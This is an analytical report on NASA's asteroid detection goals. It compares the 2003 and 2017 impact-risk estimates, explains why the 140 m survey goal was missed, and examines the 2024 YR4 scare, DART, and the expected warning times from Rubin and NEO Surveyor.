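The team knew its completeness estimate was too low for large objects, because the simulation ignored every survey except LINEAR and assumed no improvements. It thought the true residual risk from large PHOs might be two or three times smaller than it had calculated. The error hardly matters for small objects, since nearly all of them would remain undiscovered anyway.

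### Recalculating the risk in 2017

In the 2003 calculation, every asteroid of a given size had the same density and speed. Stokes and colleagues instead simulated nearly 60 million impacts, covering 56 sizes from 20 m to 10 km. For each impact, they drew the asteroid's speed, angle of entry, density, strength and point of impact at random from realistic distributions. They then calculated how the asteroid would break up in the atmosphere, at what altitude it would release its energy and how much of it would reach the surface.

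The model used a population map to count the people within the area of severe blast damage or third-degree burns, whichever was larger. For ocean impacts, it calculated which stretches of coast would flood and how deeply, and estimated casualties from the depth. For impacts energetic enough to have global effects, it drew the share of the world population affected from a range based on the 2003 estimates. Stokes and colleagues used only the largest of the three casualty figures for each impact, to avoid counting the same people twice.

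The next table compares the average results per impact. The 2003 tsunami figures are the annual number of people affected divided by the impact frequency, so they still count everyone in the flooded area.

| Diameter | Blast, 2003 | Blast or heat, 2017 | Tsunami, 2003 (people affected) | Tsunami, 2017 (casualties) | Global effects, 2003 | Global effects, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2,000 | 350 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
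| 100 m | 34,000 | 7,900 | 11,000 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 m | 106,000 | 184,000 | 1.1 million | 5,100 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 m | 420,000 | 296,000 | 4 million | 30,000 | 0 | 870,000 |
| 1 km | 1.7 million | 1.6 million | 7.3 million | 230,000 | 0 | 110 million |
| 2 km | 6.7 million | 8.9 million | 7 million | 570,000 | 1.2 billion | 940 million |

The two studies give similar figures for blasts from asteroids of 250 m or more. For smaller ones the newer figures are much lower, because many stony asteroids of this size break up too high to do much damage. The damage from airbursts remains uncertain. The National Research Council describes simulations in which an exploding asteroid drives a jet of air downwards, so that 3 to 5 megatons would have been enough to flatten the forest at Tunguska, compared with earlier estimates of 10 to 20 megatons. If the lower figure is right, smaller and more frequent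 asteroids can do the same damage, and such an event happens every few hundred years instead of every 2,000. Stokes and colleagues partly allowed for this by assuming that all of the asteroid's energy goes into the blast.

The change is far larger for tsunamis. Stokes and colleagues drew on research showing that an airburst transfers very little energy to ocean waves, and that only about 1% of the energy reaching the water goes into waves. They assumed 1.5%. Their model still predicts more damage than detailed simulations do, partly because it assumes a flat ocean floor and leaves out the protection that harbours and continental shelves provide.

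The change at 1 km affects the total most. In the central case of the 2003 study, a 1 km asteroid falls below the threshold for global effects. In the 2017 simulations, half of the asteroids of this size are dense or fast enough to exceed it. The newer study also drew the severity from a triangular distribution, whose average is the mean of its lowest, most likely and highest values. For an impact of 200,000 megatons, these are 0%, 0% and 20% of the world population. The average is therefore 6.7%, or hundreds of millions of people, even though the most likely outcome is no global casualties.

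### The new totals, and a claim of 99%

With these changes, the expected casualties before surveys are about 2,500 a year, of which 2,435 are from global effects, 47 from blast and heat, and 3 from tsunamis. Asteroids between 1 and 2 km across account for about 70% of the total, and all those under 1 km account for less than 9%.

The total may be too high. Stokes and colleagues estimate that an asteroid larger than 1 km hits about once every half a million years, and their table lists about 2,275 casualties a year from such impacts, which implies an average of 1.1 billion casualties per impact. In their simulations, however, even a 2 km asteroid causes slightly fewer than that, and about four in five asteroids above 1 km are smaller than 2 km. Weighting the simulated casualties by the size distribution from the 2003 study gives an average of roughly 630 million per impact, or about 1,250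 a year. Part of the difference may come from how the team converted its simulated sizes into the table's broader ranges, which it says affects the results. The apparent doubling of the risk since 2003 therefore deserves little weight.

Stokes and colleagues projected that existing surveys would reduce the risk to about 180 casualties a year by 2023, and that a new survey that removed 90% of the risk from asteroids too small to have global effects would reduce it to below 80. Based on a cost-benefit analysis, they recommended this goal, which corresponds to finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 m.

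They also state that reaching the goal would capture 99% of the risk to human populations from an asteroid impact without warning. Their casualty figures don't support this. If fewer than 80 of 2,500 expected casualties a year remain, the surveys have retired at least 97% of the risk. Retiring 99% would mean leaving no more than 25 casualties a year. Elsewhere they put the reduction from the 2023 level at another 60%, which leaves about 72 casualties a year and again gives 97%. About three times as much risk remains at 97% as at 99%.

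The residual also depends directly on how many large asteroids are missing. Global effects make up 95% of the 180, and most of that comes from a few dozen unfound asteroids. NASA currently estimates that about 50 NEOs larger than 1 km remain to be found, while the ATLAS model gives about 114. If the higher number is right and the missing asteroids have the same mix of sizes, the residual risk from them is more than twice as large. An error of a few percentage points in completeness has little effect on the retired risk but can double the residual.

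### How much changed without any discoveries

Between the two studies, tsunamis' share of the residual risk fell from 53% to about 1%, and the share from global effects rose from 30% to 95%. New discoveries can't explain this shift. Surveys are best at finding large asteroids, so discoveries alone would have lowered the share from global effects.

The totals before surveys show the effect of the models more clearly because they include all asteroids, found or not. The 2003 study estimated that tsunamis would affect 182 people a year. The 2017 study estimated that they would flood the homes of about 40 people and cause 3 casualties a year. The drop from 182 to 40 comes mainly from the new model of how impacts make waves, and the further drop to 3 comes from counting casualties instead of everyone in the flooded area.

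The two residuals, 295 expected deaths a year in 2008 and 180 in 2023, count different things and use different damage models, so comparing them gives a misleading picture of what 15 years of searching achieved. Measuring that requires applying one set of models to both the earlier and the later catalogue. Under the 2017 models, the surveys were on course to retire about 93% of the original risk by 2023.

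The percentage of risk retired is less sensitive to the models than the number of expected deaths is. Central estimates of expected deaths before surveys range from 1,168 to about 2,500 a year, partly because the studies differ on how many people an impact would kill. Halving the deaths from every impact would halve both the original and the residual risk, leaving the percentage unchanged. The percentage changes only when a new model shifts risk between asteroid sizes that surveys have covered well and sizes they have covered badly, as the tsunami revision did.

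### The average and the worst cases

In almost every year, asteroids kill nobody. The average of 180 casualties a year comes from spreading the casualties from rare disasters, some of which would kill hundreds of millions of people, over very long periods.

An exceedance curve keeps the small and large disasters apart. For every number of casualties k, it gives the rate λ(k) at which impacts cause at least that many. The average is the sum of all these rates:

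R = λ(1) + λ(2) + λ(3) + …

If an impact that kills 100 million people or more happens once in a million years, it adds at least 100 deaths a year to the average. An impact that kills 10,000 people every 10,000 years adds only 1 death a year, although it happens a hundred times as often.

Stokes and colleagues compared three such curves: one for the whole PHO population, one for the objects they expected to remain undiscovered in 2023, and one for those left after reaching the 90% goal. For events with 10,000 casualties or more, all three curves show about the same annual probability. For events with a million or more, they differ by up to a factor of 100. Surveys have greatly lowered the probability of a global catastrophe, as estimated from the catalogue, but have done little to lower that of a disaster on the scale of a city.

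According to Stokes and colleagues, the asteroid discoveries up to 2023 reduce average casualties by a factor of about ten. At a probability of one in a million per year, they reduce the number of casualties by a factor of more than 100, so the average understates the reduction for rare events.

The smaller disasters come mostly from asteroids that surveys had barely begun to find. NASA's 2003 team used a population map to work out how often blasts from impacts would kill different numbers of people:

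| Deaths from the blast | Average time between such impacts | Most common size of asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 1,500 years | 50 m |
| More than 10,000 | 3,400 years | 70 m |
| More than 100,000 | 9,700 years | 70 m |
| More than 1 million | 70,000 years | 100 m |

About three quarters of the impacts in this calculation kill nobody, because they happen over oceans or uninhabited land. The time between impacts rises only slowly as the death toll increases to 10,000, because few populated places are so isolated that a blast would kill only a handful of people. In the team's simulation of the surveys, more than 99% of PHOs under 140 m remained undiscovered, so the surveys barely changed these frequencies.

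### The chance of a catastrophe per century

People who worry mainly about human extinction need a different number, because a billion deaths count as only a thousand times worse than a million in a calculation of expected deaths. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore compares the chance of a large impact in an average century with the chance in the next century, given what surveys have found.

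Based on NASA's December 2025 counts, there are about 920 asteroids larger than 1 km, of which 50 have not been found. Each has an average chance of 1.6 in a billion per year of hitting Earth, so the chance of an impact in an average century is about 1 in 7,000. If only the 50 unfound asteroids can still hit Earth in the next hundred years, the chance falls to about 1 in 125,000.

Most impacts of this size would not threaten the survival of humanity. In simulations by Stokes and colleagues, only asteroids larger than about 4 km could affect everyone on Earth. They estimated that there are 40.67 NEOs brighter than H 15, or larger than about 3 km, of which astronomers had already found 40. At the same average impact chance per asteroid, the chance of an impact from this group is about 1 in 150,000 in an average century and 1 in 9 million in the next one. The second figure is only a rough guide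 because it depends on an expected 0.67 undiscovered asteroids.

These figures leave out long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to circle the Sun. NASA's 2003 team separately estimated that these comets account for about 10 expected deaths a year, roughly 1% of the risk from asteroids before surveys. Surveys can't catalogue them decades in advance, so their risk remains as the asteroid risk falls. If the estimate still holds, they would add about 6% to the 180 casualties a year projected for 2023, and at least 13% to the fewer than 80 expected at the 90% goal. They matter even more for extinction, because the team thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that they cause most impacts large enough for mass extinctions.

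## Choosing the size threshold and judging the goal met

The 1 km survey threshold came from a judgement about which impacts could harm the whole world, while the 140 m threshold came from a calculation of how much risk a search could remove for its cost.

### Why 1 km

The 1992 Spaceguard report concluded that NEOs larger than 1 km posed the greatest hazard and that a comprehensive survey could find most of them within a decade, according to *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General. In 1994 a House committee asked NASA to catalogue all such objects on Earth-crossing orbits within ten years. In 1998 NASA adopted a less demanding goal of cataloguing 90% within ten years.

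Grav and colleagues cite an estimate that objects 1 km or larger posed about 90% of the total impact risk, so it made sense to start with them. But the effects of an impact don't change sharply at 1 km. NASA's 2003 team thought global effects might begin anywhere between about 1 and 2.5 km, so the 1 km threshold is at the cautious end of that range. A NASA table in the 2014 audit lists a "low global effect" for objects as small as 600 m.

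### Why 140 m

To decide the smallest objects a future search should look for, NASA's 2003 team considered ground telescopes with 1 to 8 m mirrors and space telescopes with 0.5 to 2 m mirrors. The team simulated how many hazardous objects each system, and several combinations, would find, allowing for weather and sky brightness. It then compared the cost of building and running each system with the value of the risk it would remove.

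NASA's team recommended removing 90% of the risk from potentially hazardous objects under 1 km. Including the large asteroids it would also find, such a search would cut expected casualties from about 300 a year to fewer than 30. Several systems could do this within 20 years for $236 million to $397 million. The 140 m threshold comes from the team's calculation that a catalogue 90% complete down to that size would remove the required 90% of the risk. The team thought a search could catalogue objects down to about 50 m with enough time and money.

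The result depended heavily on tsunamis, which accounted for about three quarters of the combined blast and tsunami risk that the team expected to remain in 2008. Tsunamis were worst for asteroids of 200 to 250 m, while blast damage peaks for asteroids of around 80 m, so a team that ignored tsunamis might well have chosen a lower threshold.

In 2017 Stokes and colleagues cut the tsunami estimate to almost nothing but kept the 140 m threshold, though the case for it had changed. They expected blasts and tsunamis to cause only about 10 of the 180 casualties a year remaining in 2023, and a search down to 140 m to bring the total below 80. At least 90 of the 100 casualties avoided must therefore come from asteroids large enough to have global effects. On these figures, the main benefit of searching for 140 m asteroids is that the same telescopes would find most of the undiscovered large ones.

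The price had also gone up. Stokes and colleagues estimated that a search would cost $750 million to $2 billion and last 9 to 25 years, and concluded that it would need a space telescope. They valued the remaining risk at about $757 million a year, including property damage. If that figure falls in proportion to casualties, cutting casualties from 180 to 80 a year is worth about $420 million a year, so even the most expensive system would pay for itself within about five years of finishing the catalogue. This calculation assumes that finding an asteroid prevents all the damage it would do, which is true only if someone can act on the warning.

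### Counting asteroids or counting risk

Both teams advised NASA to state its goals as the statistical risk that a search eliminates. Congress instead defined the goal as a number of objects above a given size.

A count is easier to audit than a risk target, because anyone can look up how many asteroids are in the catalogue, and a new theory about tsunamis doesn't change that number. Estimates of the remaining risk can change even if the search stays the same. The 2003 team expected a catalogue 90% complete above 140 m to leave fewer than 30 casualties a year, while Stokes and colleagues expected the same catalogue to leave just under 80. If Congress had written "fewer than 30 casualties a year" into law, NASA could have done everything the 2003 team asked for and still failed, because later researchers revised their models of global effects.

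Completeness estimates can also be revised. The 2014 audit reported that NASA had found about 10% of asteroids above 140 m. The NASA Office of Inspector General's 2025 audit, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, gives 24% for September 2014. Both figures are for the same year, so new discoveries can't explain the difference, and NASA must have changed how it estimated the share.

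The brightness used to mark the 1 km threshold can change. According to the National Research Council, astronomers assumed an average albedo of 0.11 for many years, then raised it to 0.14, which lowered the estimated diameter of an asteroid of a given brightness by more than 10%. Under the size formula, this moved the 1 km threshold from an absolute magnitude (H) of about 18.0 to 17.75. Based on the density of asteroids near that threshold in NEOMOD2, the change removed roughly 200 asteroids, both discovered and undiscovered, from the "larger than 1 km" group.

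The argument for a risk goal is that it directs money toward the largest risks. On the 2003 figures, finding one 2 km asteroid removes as much risk as finding a thousand 250 m asteroids, but a count treats it the same as finding one 250 m asteroid. A count therefore gives no reason to run the search the 2003 team wanted, which would eliminate as much risk as possible per dollar.

NASA proposed a small step in this direction in its first report to Congress under the 2005 Act. It asked for the 90% goal to apply only to potentially hazardous objects, since most NEOs never come close enough to Earth's orbit to be a threat. In 2025, the auditors still described the goal as covering all NEOs of at least 140 m, although NASA has written the requirements for its next space telescope in terms of hazardous objects. The difference is small in practice because a telescope surveying the sky finds both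 kinds at nearly the same rate.

A risk goal also needs a carefully chosen starting point. Under the 2017 models, existing surveys were on course to retire about 93% of the original risk by 2023. They would so have met a goal of retiring 90% of all asteroid risk with more than half of the asteroids above 140 m still undiscovered. The 2003 team avoided this by applying its 90% goal only to the risk from objects under 1 km.

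NASA could get most of the benefits of both by publishing the count for each size range and multiplying it by casualty figures from a single damage model, kept fixed for, say, ten years. Only discoveries and better measurements of the asteroids would then change the score, and finding a large asteroid would still change it more than finding a small one.

### How NASA met the 1 km goal

The deadline was the end of 2008. In 2010 the National Research Council thought that surveys might have found 85% of the asteroids above 1 km. Grav and colleagues say the goal was met around 2010, about two years late. They rely on Amy Mainzer and co-authors' 2011 analysis of data from the WISE satellite and on Mikael Granvik and co-authors' 2018 population model.

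Nobody could have declared the goal met without a new estimate of the total. The 2003 team had estimated about 1,100. In July 2014 NASA knew of 862 such asteroids, or 78% of that estimate, but it reported 95% because it was by then using a lower total. Part of the difference is legitimate, because the change in assumed albedo probably reduced both the total and the number found.

Some estimates still leave doubt about whether the goal has been met. The ATLAS model implies that astronomers had found only about 88% by early 2023, although 90% is within its margin of error. By NASA's figures, completeness is about 95%, the same as in 2014. Grav and colleagues list 44 discoveries of objects this bright between 2015 and 2022, yet NASA's count rose by only 11 between July 2014 and December 2025. Revised brightness measurements presumably moved most of the others below the brightness threshold.

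### Why NASA missed the 140 m goal

In August 2020, four months before the deadline for 90% completeness, the surveys had reached 44% on Harris and Chodas's estimate of the total and about 38% on NEOMOD2's.

NASA had told Congress that 90% by 2020 was possible if other agencies shared time on two large observatories, one opening by 2010 and the other by 2014, and NASA had a dedicated asteroid telescope by 2015. The shared observatories alone would be enough for 83%. The dedicated telescope has not launched, and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, a large shared telescope of the kind NASA was counting on, began its main survey only in 2026.

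The main reason was a lack of money. According to the National Research Council, the administration did not budget for the goal and Congress approved no new funding, so there was little progress in the first five years. The programme received $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009. At that rate, the cheapest search system in the 2003 study would have taken the programme's entire budget for 59 years.

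By 2014 the programme's budget had grown to $40 million, but the NASA Office of Inspector General found that its management had not expanded to match. One executive oversaw dozens of grants and contracts, with no milestones for tracking progress. Managers couldn't tell the auditors what resources the programme needed. The programme had recently awarded $6.5 million over five years to the LINEAR survey, although LINEAR's ability to detect NEOs had declined steeply.

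In 2020 the NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that NASA had consistently underfunded the programme. The auditors expected NASA to reach the goal only in 2040 unless it got much more money for an infrared space telescope. According to the Space Foundation, Mainzer later told a House subcommittee that NASA had missed the deadline because it lacked sensitive enough telescopes. The two explanations are compatible, since the missing money would have paid for such telescopes.

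NASA then committed to building the space telescope, called NEO Surveyor, but had to revise the plan in 2022 because of funding constraints. The estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and the launch slipped from 2026 to 2028. The 2025 audit found that the planetary defence office had a single full-time civil servant. The budget for finding and tracking asteroids from the ground was $41 million, almost the same as in 2014 before adjusting for inflation. Staff at two observatories told the auditors that overdue maintenance was affecting their work, just as the new telescopes were about to find many more asteroids that would need follow-up observations.

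Using a limit of H 23, Grav and colleagues estimate that surveys would have to find another 22,000 objects to reach 90% completeness. Between 2016 and 2022, surveys found an average of about 730 a year. At that rate, existing telescopes alone would take about 30 years, and longer if discoveries slow down as the objects that are easy to find run out.

### What Rubin and NEO Surveyor should find

Rubin has an 8.4 m mirror and returns to most of its survey area every three or four nights. Its ten-year survey officially began at the end of June 2026 (UW News, *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky*, 2026), so it should run until mid-2036.

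NEO Surveyor is smaller, with a 50 cm telescope, but it will detect the heat of asteroids and can therefore find dark ones more easily. It will operate about 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun, where it can search parts of the sky that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground. NASA (2026) reported on 26 October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. The agency has committed to launching by June 2028, and The Space Review has reported that the mission was on track to launch as early as autumn 2027.

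The forecasts for the two telescopes rest on different assumptions:

| Search | Forecast completeness above 140 m | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin alone, 10 years | 72.4% | Nobody has found any asteroids before; software works as designed |
| NEO Surveyor and earlier finds, 5 years | about 76% | 25,000 asteroids in total; no new finds between 2023 and launch |
| NEO Surveyor and ground telescopes, 12 years | 90% (a goal) | The mission continues well past its planned five years |

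The Rubin figure comes from Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield*. They simulated ten years of Rubin's images using a synthetic asteroid population based on NEOMOD3. To count as discovered, an asteroid had to appear at least twice a night on three nights within two weeks, and the software then had a 95% chance of linking the detections into an orbit. The 95% is a design requirement, which they used because nobody had yet measured the software's real performance. They also left out the difficulty of spotting asteroids against crowded star fields such as the Milky Way. Both choices could make 72.4% somewhat optimistic.

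In the same simulation, Rubin finds 91% of asteroids above 1 km, slightly less than existing surveys have already found. Rubin covers mainly the southern sky, and ten years is probably too short for every large asteroid to come into view. Above 140 m, the current catalogue and Rubin together should do better than 72.4%. If Rubin were equally likely to find known and unknown asteroids, it would raise a catalogue that is 45% complete to 85%. The true figure should be between 72.4% and 85%, because the asteroids Rubin finds easily were often easy for earlier surveys to find.

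The forecast by Grav and colleagues shows how strong this overlap can be. They expect NEO Surveyor to detect 77% of the asteroids already in the catalogue. The known asteroids it misses add about 9 percentage points to the final completeness of 76%, so the telescope itself contributes about 67. If 38% were known beforehand, it would detect only about 61% of the unknown ones. Even a new telescope that works at different wavelengths from a different place is therefore less effective on the asteroids that are still missing than its overall detection rate suggests.

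None of these forecasts combines both new telescopes. If their detections were independent, ten years of Rubin and five of NEO Surveyor would together find about 91%. Greater overlap would lower that figure and asteroids found only by older surveys would raise it, so reaching 90% in the second half of the 2030s is plausible. The NASA Office of Inspector General expects NEO Surveyor to complete the goal within 10 to 12 years of operation, which means between late 2037 and mid-2040, depending on the launch date. The latest of these dates is no earlier than the one the office gave in 2020 for completing the goal without extra money for the telescope.

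### What the 90% leaves out

A 139 m asteroid does almost as much damage as a 141 m one but doesn't count towards the goal. Asteroids around 80 m across, the size at which the risk from blasts peaks, don't count either. In 2022, 77% of newly discovered near-Earth asteroids were fainter than H 23, or smaller than about 90 m at the usual albedo, and almost none of them counted in the official measure of progress.

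The new telescopes will widen this gap. Holler, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset*, expect NEO Surveyor to detect 200,000 to 300,000 NEOs, some only about 20 m across. Even on the highest estimates of how many NEOs are above the size threshold, more than four in five of those detected will be too small to count toward the goal.

Finding about 250 asteroids above the size threshold raises completeness by one percentage point, whatever their sizes and orbits. A survey team that cared only about the percentage would look for the asteroids that were easiest to find, including the many that never come near Earth's orbit. Counting them all equally mattered little at first, because the most dangerous asteroids were also the easiest to see, but the large ones still missing seem to be on orbits that make them hard to observe.

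When NASA reaches 90%, about 2,500 asteroids above 140 m will still be undiscovered if its estimate of the total is right. At the average impact rate, the chance that one of them hits Earth in a given century is about 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 450 for the 14,000 that were undiscovered in December 2025. Undiscovered asteroids can be much larger than 140 m. In 2009, just after the deadline for the 1 km goal, astronomers discovered 2009 HC82, which is 2 to 3 km across and orbits the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets.

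The National Research Council therefore recommended that the search continue after a survey reaches its goal, and noted that no catalogue can stay complete because collisions change orbits and new objects keep arriving from farther out. However, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* describes a significant drop in projected planetary defence funding after fiscal year 2027, with no further discovery mission planned after NEO Surveyor.

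## What finding an asteroid changes and what it leaves

Finding an asteroid changes what people know but not the asteroid's orbit. Even a survey that reached 90% completeness could prevent an impact only if somebody acted on what it found.

When astronomers find an asteroid, they usually learn that it will miss Earth. Very rarely, they may learn that it will hit, and a space agency could then try to push it off course. Only the push would change the asteroid's path, although an early enough warning would also allow people to leave the area.

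### What a search does to the odds

In a hypothetical group of 100 undiscovered asteroids, each has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth this century, so the chance that one of them hits is about 100 in a million. A survey then finds 90 of them, and astronomers work out their orbits.

All 90 will almost certainly miss. If so, the estimated chance of an impact falls to 10 in a million, a tenth of what it was. But there is a 90 in a million chance that one of them is on course for Earth, which would raise the estimate to nearly 100%.

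If a million worlds each carried out this search, about 90 would find an asteroid that was going to hit. In the rest, the ten asteroids that each search missed would cause about 10 impacts in total. That makes about 100 impacts, the same number as without a search.

If every world can deflect the asteroids it finds in time, only the 10 impacts from undiscovered asteroids remain. If half of the deflections fail, there are 55. In general, for N asteroids that each have a chance p of hitting, the chance of an impact is about:

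N × p × (1 − C × s)

C is the share of asteroids found, and s is the share of the found asteroids on course for Earth that somebody deflects in time. The residual-risk formula contains only 1 − C, so it measures what a future search will prevent only if s is 1.

The risk that surveys have already retired doesn't depend on deflection. Astronomers expect none of the known asteroids larger than 1 km to hit Earth in the next hundred years, even if nobody can deflect one. Finding these asteroids showed that the danger was smaller than the average impact rate suggested, but it did not prevent any impacts this century.

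The value of future searches depends on s. By NASA's figures, going from 45% to 90% completeness for asteroids larger than 140 m means finding about 11,500 more. At the average impact rate, there is about a 1 in 540 chance that one of them will hit Earth within a century. Finding them could save lives this century only in that case, and how many would depend on what people did in response.

Stokes and colleagues were fairly open about this assumption, describing their damage estimate as an upper bound on the benefit of a search because a warning might prevent only part of the damage. They presumed that cataloguing an asteroid well ahead would leave years or decades to deflect it or break it up, which would save both people and buildings. If the warning came days to months ahead, they expected evacuation to save lives but most infrastructure to be lost.

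Evacuation would do little against the largest asteroids, because people can't evacuate from a worldwide change in climate.

### "Eliminated" and "characterized"

NASA's 2003 study team wrote that a catalogue 90% complete above 140 m would "eliminate" 90% of the risk from asteroids under 1 km, and expected the search to reduce the average casualty rate. In NASA's 2017 study, Stokes and colleagues wrote that such a catalogue would amount to "characterizing" 90% of that risk, and expected the search to reduce the "average casualty rate uncertainty".

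The change in wording was only partial. The 2003 team's first recommendation already refers to risk "eliminated (or characterized)", and the 2017 study still uses "eliminate" in several places. Both studies also contain almost identical sentences acknowledging that a catalogue doesn't eliminate the hazard.

Calling the risk from a discovered asteroid "eliminated" is reasonable if the asteroid will miss, but wrong if it will hit, at least until somebody deflects it. "Characterized" is correct in both cases, but characterizing risk is a poor goal, because a survey could do it very well and still discover an asteroid only a week before it destroyed a city.

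A third wording, also in the 2017 study, is more precise. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New report assesses status of detecting near-Earth asteroids* includes a comment on the study that finding the larger asteroids early will eliminate most of the risk of an "unwarned" impact. This is true even if nobody can deflect an asteroid, because discovery provides warning, though the value of that warning depends on how long it is.

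### How the odds for 2024 YR4 rose and collapsed

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed close to Earth. They estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 m across. Three independent groups then calculated a 1% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*. That probability was high enough for the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue a threat notice, which ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes as the network's first.

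The odds kept rising as more observations came in, reaching 3.1% by 18 February 2025, The Space Review reported. Within days, further observations had brought them down to practically zero.

The estimated chance of impact normally rises and then collapses for an asteroid that will narrowly miss. Suppose that, based on the observations so far, the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.3 million km long, and Earth, about 13,000 km wide, lies on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 420,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.1%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Once the line is short enough to exclude Earth, the chance drops to zero. This should happen for about 97 in 100 asteroids that reach a 3.1% chance.

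The asteroid was moving away and fading, and ground-based telescopes lost sight of it after March 2025 and would not be able to see it again until 2028. If it had faded a few weeks earlier, governments would have had to wait years to find out whether it would hit. The possible impact sites included Lagos and Mumbai.

During those weeks, 2024 YR4 already counted as found. Scientific American reports that astronomers know of about 16,000 near-Earth asteroids of roughly this size and that another 215,000 remain undiscovered. At the average impact rate, there was about a 0.3% chance that one of those 215,000 would hit Earth by the end of 2032. When its impact probability peaked, 2024 YR4 alone was therefore about ten times as likely to hit by then as all the undiscovered asteroids of its size combined. A risk calculation that counts only undiscovered asteroids would have left it out.

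After astronomers ruled out an impact on Earth, the asteroid could still have hit the Moon. James Webb Space Telescope observations in May 2025 raised the estimated chance of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3%. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) reports these figures and examines whether debris from such an impact could damage satellites.

The possibility remained until February 2026, when Webb observed the asteroid twice more. By then it was about 25 times too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three groups measured its position independently and their results agreed closely. The new positions cut the uncertainty in the 2032 forecast from 23,000 km to about 720 km. The asteroid should pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km.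 The paper also rules out any impact on Earth in the next hundred years, including one in 2047 that had been a remote possibility.

De Wit and colleagues expect such cases to become more common. New telescopes will find many more asteroids tens of metres across, and most will fade before ground-based telescopes can determine their orbits precisely. The time available for follow-up observations on telescopes like Webb may then limit how well astronomers can assess the danger. They had only two suitable opportunities to observe 2024 YR4 with Webb in 2026, even though its position made it easier to observe than is typical for asteroids of its size.

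### Whether anyone could have deflected it

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART, traveling at about 22,500 km/h, into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision changed Dimorphos's orbit. ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) reports that it also changed the pair's path around the Sun. DART was the first demonstration that people can redirect an asteroid.

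DART successfully tested asteroid deflection, but it did not create a standing defence system. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that Nancy Chabot, the planetary scientist at Johns Hopkins University who led the mission, told a scientific meeting there was no second DART "just lying around". She said that if an asteroid like 2024 YR4 had been heading for Earth, there would have been no way to actively deflect it at that time.

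If an asteroid is thirty years from hitting the Earth, the lack of a spacecraft on standby matters little because there is time to build one. 2024 YR4 was found less than eight years before its possible impact. Simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggest that a single spacecraft like DART could deflect a 90 m asteroid, but that the small change in its speed would take ten years to add up to a miss. A 50 m asteroid on course to graze the Earth might have needed only one such spacecraft. A more direct hit might have required several, which could have broken the asteroid into pieces still large enough to do damage.

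Patrick Michel, who leads the science team of ESA's Hera mission, told Scientific American that stopping 2024 YR4 would have been possible but would have left no room for error. Engineers looked for a spacecraft already in flight that could inspect the asteroid, but found none that could reach it. They also considered a nuclear device. Livermore's research suggests that a one-megaton explosion close by could vaporise a 100 m asteroid, but using nuclear weapons in space is technically illegal.

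Deciding when to start would have been difficult, because a mission in time for 2032 might have had to begin before anyone knew whether the asteroid would hit. Participants in a US exercise faced a similar problem with an imaginary asteroid that telescopes could not observe again for more than six months (Michigan Public, 2024). They discussed waiting, sending a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid, or building a more expensive one that could stay near it and perhaps change its path.

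DART is weaker evidence that we could deflect the large asteroids that account for most of the expected deaths. At equal density, a 1 km asteroid has about 1,400 times the mass of a 90 m one, so the same push would change its speed by about 1/1,400 as much. Deflecting it would take far more force, far more time or both. For the few dozen asteroids of this size that surveys have not found, s could therefore be well below 1 unless we have a very long warning time.

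Hera was due to reach Dimorphos in 2026 to study the results of the collision in detail. China plans to launch its own deflection test in 2027.

### How much warning Rubin would give

In *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) tested how early Rubin would find asteroids on course for Earth. Real impactors are too rare for this, so the team took orbits from NEOMOD3 and shifted each asteroid's timing to make it and Earth arrive at about the same time at the point where their paths cross. This gave 17,424 simulated impactors, with impact dates spread evenly over Rubin's ten-year survey.

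| Diameter | Simulated impactors | Found by Rubin | Found more than a year ahead | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 14,419 | 10.5% | 0.4% | 12 days |
| 20–50 m | 2,747 | 26.8% | 2.1% | 22 days |
| 50–140 m | 199 | 50.3% | 10.1% | 106 days |
| Over 140 m | 59 | 79.7% | 39.0% | 3.3 years |

Rubin finds 79.7% of the impactors above 140 m, somewhat more than the 72.4% forecast for all asteroids of that size. But it gives more than a year's warning for only 39% of the impactors. If a spacecraft like DART needs ten years' warning to deflect a 90 m asteroid, even a year would be too short.

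Only 59 of the simulated asteroids are larger than 140 m, so the 39% is 23 objects, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 52%. The 79.7% may also be too high, because the paper's breakdown by warning time accounts for only 64.4% of the large impactors. The higher figure may include asteroids that Rubin's software identifies only after they would have hit. The results for the smallest group are consistent with this, because Cheng and colleagues give 10.5% as the share discovered but elsewhere say that Rubin finds fewer than 6% before impact.

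However, the simulation is a severe test. Every simulated asteroid hits within ten years of the start of the survey, so the warning time cannot exceed ten years. If Rubin found an asteroid in 2030 that would hit in 2070, there would be forty years of warning. The simulation also leaves out the existing catalogue and all other telescopes. The 39% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger over the next decade from undiscovered asteroids, but it understates the warning for impacts later in the century.

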